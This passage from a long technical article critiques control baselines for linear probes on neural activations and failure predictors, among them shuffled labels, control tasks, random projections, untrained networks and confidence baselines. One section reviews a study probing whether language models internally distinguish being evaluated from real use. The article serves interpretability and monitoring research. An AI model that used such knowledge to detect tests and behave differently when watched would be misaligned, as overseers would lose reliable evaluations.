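| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, much smaller | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The first two probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags. But the one with the large hidden layer can memorise an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its high score is weaker evidence that ELMo itself represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorises many of these arbitrary tags. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking the hidden layer, using less training data or penalising large weights could make a probe more selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe's input during training, was the most popular method at the time but did not reliably improve selectivity.

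A high control score doesn't prove that a probe memorised the real task too, but Hewitt and Liang offer some indirect evidence from the probes' mistakes. The probe with the hidden layer often mislabelled as plural singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name. The linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the more powerful probe was combining two separate clues, that a word is a name and that it ends like a plural, into its own category.

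A control task for a failure probe needs something that recurs in the training and test data, such as task type. A researcher could assign each of 200 task types a fixed random outcome and see how well the probe learns these outcomes. If it learns them easily, it could also have memorized each type's real failure rate.

If no input recurs, a control task becomes a test with random labels. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark its own random answer from A to D and attributes any score above chance to the probe's capacity. But the paper scores its probes by cross-validation, and no amount of capacity helps a probe predict random letters for unseen questions. The expected control score is 25%, so the reported selectivity of more than 25 points is essentially the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real answers and chance. The real answers were also unevenly spread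 across the four letters, so part of that gap could come from favouring the common ones. Shuffling the real answers instead of assigning random letters would have kept their proportions.

Label shuffling and true control tasks often share a name. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) permuted the labels at random, called this a control task and reported the difference between probe and control accuracy as selectivity. Their probes predicted whether two countries share a border with 81% to 87% accuracy, and the controls scored 49% to 52%. *Refit the Probe* also uses "selectivity" for its shuffled sequences. Readers can usually tell the methods apart by the control's score, because a shuffled control stays at its baseline while a true control task often scores far above it.

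### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them, since nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent random tags. *Probing via Prompting* tested this by running a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If the control score depended on the probe alone, it would be the same on both. The linear probe scored 48.75% on the trained network and 35.76% on the random one. The paper's own method, which trains a prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag, scored 74.48% on the trained network and 7.66% on the random one.

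So the control score depends on the activations too. This matters because the paper's two checks gave different results for which method was best. By selectivity, prompting was the worst of the three methods, at 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe. But prompting also scored lowest on the real part-of-speech task when applied to the random network, where a good method should find little. The authors took this as a sign that prompting learns little by itself.

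Hewitt and Liang's own results already showed this dependence. The same linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. They explained that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and they used selectivity to describe the probe and the activations together. Some of the prompting result may also have another cause, because the prefix has to work through GPT-2's own layers and may be unable to learn much when those layers have random weights. Its 7.66% therefore isn't a clean measure of its capacity to memorise.

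The objection does mean that selectivity can't be treated as a fixed property of a probe. Comparing two probes on the same activations is safer than comparing the same probe across models, where a difference in selectivity may only mean that one model's activations make the inputs easier to identify. The permutation test doesn't assume that selectivity is fixed, because it compares the results of the same training procedure on the same activations with real and shuffled labels.

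### Separating the outcome from the position

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted both methods to data in which the likely shortcut was position in the text. They had two models reason step by step and stored the activations at each token. They then copied one token's activations into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. If the model answered correctly, they labelled that token "recovering", and otherwise "failed". Averaged over 25 tasks, only 17% of the tokens were recovering for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they scored their linear probes by AUROC.

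Tokens early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this. The **origin control** gives every token at the same position one fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words, so a probe can learn the labels only from the tokens' positions. The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position, separately in each fold, so each position keeps its real success rate.

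| AUROC, averaged over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes can recognise positions to some extent. The within-position control shows that knowing each position's success rate adds only about 0.03 to 0.05 to AUROC, so position explains little of the real score on average. The one clear exception is Qwen on questions about cause and blame, where the real probe's AUROC was 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

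Two details make this comparison less strict. Each control probe used the penalty that worked best for the real labels, and a penalty chosen for the control labels might have raised the control scores. The within-position shuffle also breaks up the labels of each question, so it removes any tendency for some questions to be easier to recover than others. A probe trained on the real labels would therefore beat this control if it detected easy questions, even without using any information about individual tokens.

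Mehrafarin and Konstas also shuffled task types. They had found that probes transferred better between tasks of the same type, such as from one logic puzzle to another, than between tasks of different types. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.71 within a type and 0.65 between types. To test this difference, they shuffled the types among the 25 tasks 100,000 times, and no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one. Shuffling the 600 ordered pairs of tasks would have treated the pairs as far more independent than they are, since they involve only 25 tasks.

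## Testing with random projections, random directions and untrained networks

Instead of shuffling the labels, other controls randomise the activations, the probe's direction or the network's weights. Papers tend to call all of these "random baselines", but a high baseline score counts against the probe in only some of them.

| Control | What goes in | What is trained | Score to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
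| Noise vectors | Random numbers unrelated to the prompt | A new probe | Chance |
| Random direction | The real activations | Nothing | Near chance, on either side |
| Projected activations | The real activations times a random matrix | A new probe | Often close to the original probe's |
| Projected input features | Features of the prompt times a random matrix | A new probe | As high as those features allow |
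| Untrained network | Activations from the same architecture with random weights | A new probe | Often well above chance |

"Random projection" can mean a compressed copy of either the activations or the input, so readers need to check which one the random matrix multiplied.

### Noise vectors

In this control, a researcher replaces each activation vector with random numbers and trains a new probe on them. On held-out data, AUROC should be about 0.5, and accuracy about what a probe gets on shuffled labels. Results near these levels rule out a pipeline that would score well on any input, for example because of leaked test labels.

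Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, labelled 5,088 words and phrases from *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". A linear probe on activations from BERT, an early Google language model, was 94% accurate, compared with 47% for a probe on noise with the same variance. But 70% of the test items were "others", so the real probe was only 24 points more accurate than always answering "others". The noise probe scored below this majority baseline because it was trained with balanced class weights, which made it predict the rare labels often.

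A probe on real activations could also beat the noise control just by recognising words. The 25 causality items consist of only seven different words or phrases, and "for" and "therefore" account for 17 of the items. In the noise control, every occurrence of "therefore" gets new random numbers, so a probe can't learn to recognise the word. Giving each word one fixed random vector would be a stricter test, because a probe trained on those vectors could recognise words too.

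*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) uses a classifier to sort the errors of three vision-language models into types. The classifier reads 24 numbers from each model's layers, such as the scores of the leading candidate answers. Before running the noise test, Zhang regrouped the errors into three balanced groups, so that a classifier would gain nothing by favouring one group. Logistic regression scored 59% to 72% on the real features and 32% to 38% on noise, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Across all three kinds of classifier tested, accuracy was 21 to 40 points higher on the real features than on noise.

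One of those classifiers, a random forest, scored 52% on noise for one model. The groups may not have been exactly equal in size, and the forest may have predicted the largest group too often. This is likelier than Zhang's suggestion that the forest memorised leftover structure in the groups, because memorising noise can't help it classify held-out errors. A score this far above chance on noise needs an explanation before anyone interprets the real score.

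### A random direction

The random-direction control needs no training. The researcher draws a random vector v, scales it to length 1 and uses v·h as the score for each prompt. If random directions score near 0.5, the two groups don't differ so much that almost any direction would separate them.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used random directions as a baseline when checking whether six open models represent the difference between being tested and being used. They computed the real direction by averaging the difference in activations over 16 pairs of short prompts that mention either "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They then tested it on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer over ten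 draws.

Random directions average an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, because v and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn, and reversing v turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. The average is therefore uninformative, and the test depends on how far individual directions fall from 0.5. In this study they stayed close to 0.5, so the control rules out a difference visible from almost every direction.

This test is easy to pass when there are thousands of activations. Suppose two groups form round clouds in 4,096 dimensions, with centres three standard deviations apart. The best direction has an AUROC of 0.98. A typical random direction picks up about 1/64 of the separation, because 64 is the square root of 4,096, so its AUROC is about 0.51 or 0.49, depending on which way it points. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction can do better if the groups differ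 along the dominant ones.

Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness, but this control can't establish that. Many MASK prompts assign the model a role and pressure it to mislead someone, so a direction that detected role-play would also outperform a random one. In one model, Nemotron, averaging the score over all the prompt's tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, which means the direction separated the groups but ranked them in the wrong order. A stricter control would build directions the same way from pairs of prompts that differ in something other than evaluation.

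Random directions were a more informative comparison in another part of the study. Heidari and colleagues tested whether the probe's score predicted how strongly a model's output showed awareness of being tested, as judged by another language model. The highest rank correlation at any layer was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B. Random directions peaked at 0.134 for that model, because the best of many layers and draws will show some correlation by luck. In four of the six models, the probe's peak was lower than the random directions' peak.

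### Projecting the activations

A random projection multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix to get a shorter vector. For example, a 4,096 × 512 matrix turns 4,096 activations into 512 numbers, each a random weighted sum of the originals. The researcher then trains a new probe on the shorter vectors.

Suppose the original probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and the probe on the projection gets 0.82. The second score shows that the signal survives compression. The random matrix contains no information about the prompts or the outcomes, so everything the second probe learned about failure came from the activations. People often misread such a 0.82 as evidence that "random features" do almost as well and that the original result is therefore an artefact.

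The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, explains why this is common. In one standard version, for any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into m dimensions that keeps every squared distance between two points within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε, provided that

m ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

A suitably scaled random matrix has this property with high probability if m is somewhat larger. The required number of dimensions is:

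| Points | Within 50% | Within 20% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 332 | 1,595 | 5,921 |
| 1,000,000 | 664 | 3,189 | 11,842 |

The formula for m doesn't include the original dimension. Multiplying the number of points by a thousand only doubles m, because m grows with the logarithm of n, but halving a small tolerance roughly quadruples m. The guarantee holds for every pair of points, and most distances change much less than it allows. After projection to 512 dimensions, a typical squared distance changes by about 6%.

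A random projection can roughly preserve distances and still lower a probe's accuracy. Suppose there are again two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions, but with centres two standard deviations apart. The best probe has an AUROC of 0.92. After projection to 512 dimensions, the best possible AUROC is typically about 0.69. Two points in these clouds are typically about 90 standard deviations apart, so an error of a few per cent in the distances is enough to obscure a gap of two. At the other extreme, if the activations vary in at most 512 directions, the projection almost certainly loses nothing that a linear probe could use. Real activations usually lie between these extremes. A low score after projection therefore rules out a signal strong enough to survive compression to that size, but it doesn't show that the original probe was wrong.

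Some researchers use random projection only to save computation. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared more than 600 vision models with brain recordings from people and monkeys. To choose the layer that best predicted each brain region, they projected the activations to 30,000 dimensions before fitting linear readouts. This works only if the projection preserves the signal. For one of their datasets, which has 22,248 images, the formula gives a tolerance of about 5%. They left the projection out when they measured the effect of further training on brain data, so that it couldn't affect the comparison.

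Random projection can also serve as a baseline for a model's learned compression. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's last step shrinks each image's vector, from 1,024 numbers to 768 in the larger version. The study trained linear probes to predict how much of an image's detail lay in each of 12 frequency bands, from coarse to fine. The average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.520 before the last step and 0.518 after it. Judging from the study's averages, 20 random projections to the same size lost only about 1% of the correlation, so CLIP's learned compression kept this information about as well as random compression did. If it had scored far below the random projections, the smaller size alone couldn't have explained the loss.

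The same study shows how this baseline can be uninformative. DINOv2, another vision model, doesn't shrink its vector at the last step, so Kitessa and Zhao multiplied the vector by random square matrices that only rotate it. Their probes used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Rotating the weights along with the vectors leaves both the predictions and the penalty unchanged, so this baseline can never show a loss, although they describe the rotation as removing learned dependencies between the vectors and the targets. The fall they found at DINOv2's last step, from 0.595 to 0.508, is therefore just the difference between two probes' scores.

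### Projecting the input

This control multiplies features of the input by the random matrix, without using the model. For a failure probe, the features could be counts of 50,000 words in each prompt, compressed to 4,096 numbers to match the size of the activations. A low score means those features, in that form, aren't enough to predict failure. A high score is a problem for any claim about the model, because the same prediction is possible without its activations.

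A purely linear projection can't add anything to the features, so its main use is to match their dimension to that of the activations. Applying a nonlinear function after the projection is much more powerful. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove a version of a known result about such random features. To predict k quantities with a mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

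d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

random features, where K limits the size of each feature and R measures how complicated the quantities are as functions of the input. With enough features, a linear probe can therefore recover any quantity that depends on the input in a reasonably smooth way, even though nothing has been trained except the probe.

In their simulation, they hid two numbers in a set of 256 cosine waves and passed the waves through a small network with random weights. A width of only about 100 units was enough for a linear probe to recover both numbers almost perfectly.

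They also tried probing the input itself, without a random matrix. They had drawn scenes containing four people and two animals and used linear probes to recover each figure's position. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain, which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions. A probe on the activations of DINOv3, a leading vision model, scored 0.91, while one on the raw pixels of the same drawings, shrunk to 32 × 32, scored 0.995. Since a linear probe could recover the positions even more accurately from the pixels, a good probe score on DINOv3 is no evidence that the model had to work them out.

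### The same network without training

The last control keeps the architecture but replaces the trained weights with random ones. The researcher runs the same inputs through this untrained copy and trains a new probe on its activations. For a failure probe, the labels must come from the trained model, since the untrained copy would fail every prompt.

A probe on an untrained network often scores well above chance, because a random network passes on much of what is in its input. In the 2018 studies of sentence and grammar probes, untrained networks came close to trained ones. If the untrained network's score is low, the architecture and input alone don't explain the trained network's result. A high score means the probe could read the property without the network being trained.

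A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied a GFlowNet, a network that builds objects step by step and learns to produce a varied set of high-scoring ones. Their network assembled molecules from purchasable ingredients and was rewarded for drug-likeness, a standard score computed from a molecule's properties. They collected the network's activations for 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes on them to predict 11 properties.

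| Input to the probe | R² for drug-likeness |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.586 |
| Untrained network | 0.581 |
| Standard chemical descriptors, no network | 0.612 |

When the labels were shuffled, the probes' AUROCs on the yes-or-no properties fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, which is about chance. The probes trained on the correct labels had therefore learned something real about the molecules, but training the network had barely made that information easier to extract. The largest gain from training the network was 0.036 on any property, and probes on the untrained network did slightly better on molecular size and weight.

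Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate high-scoring molecules, but the probes weren't sensitive to that change. A S and colleagues used a single random initialisation and ran this control only on a random split of the molecules. On a stricter split, in which training and test molecules had different core structures, the trained network overtook the descriptors for drug-likeness, but they didn't test the untrained network on that split.

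### Making the comparison fair

An untrained copy of a network can score misleadingly low if the probe's settings suit only the trained network. When Kutluozen and colleagues used the same ridge penalty for both versions of DINOv3, the untrained one scored 0.33 and the trained one 0.88. When they chose the penalty for each version by cross-validation, the scores were 0.66 and 0.91. This reduced the apparent benefit of training from 0.55 to 0.25.

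The difference comes from the scale of the activations. The untrained activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones. If activations are five times smaller, the weights must be five times larger to make the same prediction, which makes the ridge penalty 25 times as large. A fixed penalty coefficient therefore constrained the untrained probe much more.

Standardising every activation to the same variance removes most of this problem, provided the researcher does it for both networks and uses only the training data. The penalty must still be tuned separately for each network, because the useful information may lie in high-variance directions in one and low-variance directions in the other. The same applies to random projections, since some random matrices shorten the vectors.

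The number of activations should match too. With tuned penalties, the untrained networks scored higher the wider they were:

| Network | Activations per image | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| DINOv3, base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DINOv3, large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

These networks differ in more than width, so the table can't isolate the effect of width. But the gap between the large trained DINOv3 and the small untrained one is 0.46, while the gap between the trained and untrained large versions is 0.17. The untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained one.

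A fair comparison can still miss what training changed, as it did with the molecules. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also predict the activations from the probed properties and measure how much of the variance the properties explain. If 12 independent properties each fill one of 768 equally variable directions, a linear probe can recover them all perfectly, yet they explain only 12/768 of the variance, or 1.6%. For the base DINOv3, the share explained was 2% before training and 19% after. The difference is much clearer than with the ordinary probes, and it suggests that training made the positions a larger part of what the network represents.

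The reverse score can also mislead, because an untrained network can score high. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, the properties explained 61% of the variance in the untrained DINOv3's activations and only 9% in the trained one's. Shape, size and position account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so a random network whose activations stay close to its input scores well. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a low reverse score as evidence against the claim that the properties dominate the activations, but don't treat a high one as proof of it.

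### Which control answers which doubt

| Doubt about the probe | Control |
|---|---|
| The pipeline might score well on any input | Noise vectors, or shuffled labels |
| Almost any direction might separate the two groups | Random directions, with the spread of their scores |
| A compression step might have lost more than its smaller size explains | Activations projected at random to the same size |
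| The input might be enough to predict the label | Input features, with or without a random projection |
| The property might be readable without any training | An untrained copy, with its own tuned penalty |

None of these controls replaces the majority baseline. Zhang's logistic regression for Qwen2.5-VL beat noise by 21 points on the balanced groups. It was 68% accurate on the study's actual error types, but 79% of Qwen's errors were of one type, so always predicting that type would have been 11 points more accurate.

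## Testing whether the probe reads more than the difficulty of the question

A per-category baseline uses one failure rate for every question in a category, but those questions can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a model always gets half of a category's questions right and the other half wrong. The baseline is then 50%, and a probe that recognised the hard questions would be 100% accurate. It would also score higher on the real labels than on nearly every shuffle of them within the category. Yet this would not show that the probe could detect how a particular attempt was going.

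Difficulty here means the model's own failure rate on a question over many attempts. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured how well difficulty alone predicts success, using 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each answer by the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other answer. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, and published AUROCs for probes that read activations during reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95.

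A researcher can test whether the probe detects more than the question's difficulty by comparing it with a predictor that is given only the question, or by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same question.

### Comparing the probe with a question-only baseline

A question-only baseline predicts the outcome from information available before the model runs, such as the question's wording, length and topic. The researcher trains and tests it on the same folds as the probe. A fold with unusually easy questions then tends to raise both scores, so its effect partly cancels out in the difference between them.

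*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* introduced ConfabQA for this kind of comparison. In many question sets the model knows most of the facts from before its training cutoff and few of the later ones, so a probe can predict success by recognising the date. ConfabQA therefore includes obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. Qwen3-1.7B probably saw these in training but gets most of them wrong:

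| Category | Questions | Right | Refused | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 | 62.2% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 | 33.3% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 | 19.5% |
| All | 784 | 235 | 147 | 402 | 30.0% |

The paper fits four question-only baselines, all of them logistic regressions. With their accuracy at predicting whether Qwen answers correctly, they are:

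- word and word-pair counts, with more weight on rarer terms (76.7%);
- simple features of the text, such as its length, its number of capitalised words and any year it names (77.3%);
- those features plus the domain (77.9%);
- those features plus the domain and the category (80.0%).

The last baseline is a demanding one, because the category is a human's guess at how hard the question is. The paper compares the probe's best layer with whichever of the four does best on each task:

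| What the probe predicts | Questions | Majority baseline | Best question-only baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right or not, before the cutoff | 296 | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right or not, obscure facts | 153 | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
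| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

On the questions from before the cutoff, the probe's accuracy is 32 points above the majority baseline but only 3 points above the best question-only baseline. In all three rows about correctness, the margin over the best question-only baseline is smaller than the typical variation in the probe's accuracy between folds, which was 3 to 6 points.

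The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because its score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best from four versions. With shuffled labels, the probe's margin over the word-count baseline still averaged +0.6 points, and it exceeded +1.3 points one time in 20. There is still likely a small real signal over all the questions. In 30 random subsets with equal numbers of right and not-right answers, the margin averaged +4.3 points and never fell below +1.7.

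The probe does better at telling refusals from wrong answers. All 147 refusals were on questions from after the cutoff, so recognising the date would help on the full set, but the probe's margin over word counts is even larger among those later questions alone. However, Qwen graded its own answers. A stricter regrade by a Google model with web search agreed with Qwen on 87% of them, and using the stricter labels cut the margin from 7.7 to 3.9 points.

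We should expect refusals to be easier to predict than errors. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe reads the last layer just before the model picks its first word, so the activations there must encode that choice. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the paper points out that the model need not represent correctness at all.

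### Llama's larger margins

The paper repeated the test with Llama 3.2 3B and with two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. These are the probe's average margins in points over the best question-only baseline, on subsets balanced as before:

| Question set | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| ConfabQA | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| PopQA | +4.4 | +24.9 |
| TriviaQA | +9.6 | +21.3 |

On the full ConfabQA set, the probe for Llama was 94.3% accurate and the best question-only baseline 91.8%. The margin is small because the question alone is a strong predictor of whether Llama will answer correctly. Llama answered 80.7% of the earlier questions correctly but only 0.2% of the later ones.

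Llama's margins on the other two sets are too large for the choice of layer to explain. Model size probably doesn't explain them either, since the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, so the probe may have been detecting upcoming refusals, which count as failures, but margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained when the paper excluded refusals. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the cause may be a stage of Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong.

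These results show that Llama's activations predict success better than the tested features of the question do, but they don't rule out that the probe reads only difficulty. A word-count classifier can't tell a famous name from an obscure one if it has seen neither in training, whereas Llama's activations may well reflect how familiar a name is. Llama also answered each question only once, so the data don't show whether it usually gets a given question wrong or just happened to that time.

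A stronger baseline would be a probe on the activations of a model that didn't write the answers, as in the earlier study of clarifying questions.

### Adding the activations to the baseline

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can miss information that the probe adds. If the two are equally accurate but make different mistakes, a predictor that combines them can beat both. The November 2026 version of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* has a clear example. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token, on logic puzzles where the model must decide from given facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

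The probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reads the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, using only answers that haven't yet stated a conclusion. On 599 puzzles it predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities of the tokens the model had written gave only 0.515. But the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof, which are both facts about the question, gave 0.686 without any activations. The study then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and put six facts about each one into the baseline:

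| Predictor, harder puzzles | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of them together | 0.734 |

The activations and the full baseline differ by 0.002 in AUROC, but adding the activations to that baseline raises its AUROC by 0.053, so the two seem to hold partly different information. Similarly, the probe's margin of −2.5 points on ConfabQA's obscure facts doesn't prove that the activations held no additional information there.

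The increase of 0.053 is uncertain. Only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong, and the 95% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excluded zero also depended on how the software broke ties when assigning questions to folds. It excluded zero in 16 of 31 random tie-breaking orders.

Earlier versions of the study built the combined predictor by compressing 24,576 activations and a handful of other features together, keeping only the directions with the most variance. On one dataset the other features ended up with 0.011% of the weight, so the predictor was effectively just the probe. The November version compresses only the activations and adds the other features afterwards.

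Bulut also added measurements from the model to a difficulty baseline, following an analysis plan fixed in advance. The baseline used each mathematics problem's difficulty rating, topic and simple text features, plus which of two small models was answering. Adding 15 summaries of the model's output probabilities and activations over the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 33 test runs, the interval for the increase ran from −0.054 to 0.167, which is too wide to establish a moderate gain or rule one out.

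### Comparing the probe with the model's confidence

A confidence baseline predicts mistakes from the model's output probabilities, which are easy to record and often lower when the model is about to make one. Comparing a probe with this baseline tests whether the activations add any information to those probabilities. Unlike a question-only baseline, a confidence baseline uses information from the run itself. A probe that only matches it may still be reading the model's state, but an operator could get the same warning without the probe.

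Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this control to text prediction. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any token. Loss on ordinary text isn't the same as answering a question wrongly, so the result applies to failure probes only by analogy.

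To remove confidence, Carmichael used a partial correlation. This ranks all the values, removes the part of the probe's scores and of the losses that confidence predicts, and correlates what is left. With a single control z, the partial correlation of x and y is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose a probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the loss and 0.6 with low confidence, and low confidence correlates at 0.7 with the loss. The partial correlation between the score and the loss, controlling for confidence, is (0.5 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51), or about 0.14, so confidence alone accounts for most of the probe's apparent skill.

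In GPT-2, the probe's correlation with loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for confidence and the overall size of the activations. This 44% drop was the smallest among the 14 models tested; the average drop was 60.3%. Also controlling for the entropy of the output probabilities lowered GPT-2's correlation to 0.211. So confidence accounts for much of what these probes detect, but some signal usually remains. Hardly any remained in Llama 3.2 3B, where the correlation was 0.091 and fell to about zero when the control allowed for a nonlinear effect of confidence.

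Carmichael also reports that a probe flagging 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the errors that a confidence monitor missed. As a baseline, flagging a random 20% of answers would catch about one in five of those errors.

A confidence baseline predicts more on some tasks than on others. On ConfabQA, Qwen gave the words in its correct answers an average probability of about 0.90 and the words in its other answers about 0.86, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Its refusals were fluent and confident, so low confidence wouldn't have identified them.

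### Why pooled AUROC hides the individual attempt

A question-only baseline controls for difficulty only to the extent that its features capture it. Comparing repeated attempts by the same model at the same task controls for difficulty completely, because the difficulty is identical for every attempt.

AUROC is an average over failure-success pairs, each worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Some pairs come from the same task and the rest from different tasks, so the overall average is a weighted average of the two groups:

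pooled AUROC = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between,

where λ is the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same task. If task u has P_u failures and N_u successes, then

λ = Σ P_u N_u / (Σ P_u · Σ N_u).

Take the two Django tasks from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. The agent failed one of ten attempts at the easy task and nine of ten at the hard one. A predictor that knows only these failure rates gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes in total, which makes 100 pairs:

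| Failure | Success | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Same task | Same task | 18 | 9 |
| All | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. The within-task AUROC is 0.50 because every attempt at a task gets the same score, so all 18 within-task pairs are ties. λ is 0.18, and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

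λ shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. If an agent makes ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, each failed attempt can be compared with at most nine successes at the same task, but possibly thousands at other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated a λ of 0.00068 for one such dataset. If a predictor went from guessing to perfectly separating successes from failures at the same task, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.00034. With one attempt per task, λ is zero, so pooled AUROC can't measure this ability.

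The within-task AUROC weights each task by its number of success-failure pairs, P_u × N_u. A task the agent always solves or always fails has no pairs, so it doesn't count. When failures are rare, this can exclude most of the data. For a task with a 3% failure rate, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 11% in four attempts and 26% in ten. Tasks near an even split also get more weight, since five failures in ten attempts make 25 pairs and one failure makes nine.

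Probes that read the end of the prompt, such as ConfabQA's, can't be tested this way. They give every attempt at a task the same score, so their within-task AUROC would always be 0.5.

Estimating difficulty from past attempts can give a misleading AUROC if researchers leave out the attempt they are scoring, as they often do to be fair to the other predictors. On the easy Django task, the failed attempt then gets a risk of 0/9, because the other nine all succeeded, while each successful attempt gets 1/9. The failure always ranks lowest, so the within-task AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Bulut explains that this is an artefact of the arithmetic. The right reference for having no information about the attempt is still 0.5.

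### Agents attempting the same task again

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied the decomposition to several large collections of agent runs. One has about 80,000 attempts at programming tasks by three Llama models. The study trained predictors on the agent's visible behaviour after a fixed number of turns, such as the length of its messages and the errors it ran into:

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
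|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Behaviour, first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour, first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Behaviour, first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Task's failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor in the last row, which the study calls a difficulty oracle, uses no information from the current attempt, yet it has by far the highest pooled AUROC. However, it needs past outcomes. A predictor that used only the task's text and code repository name had a pooled AUROC of 0.598.

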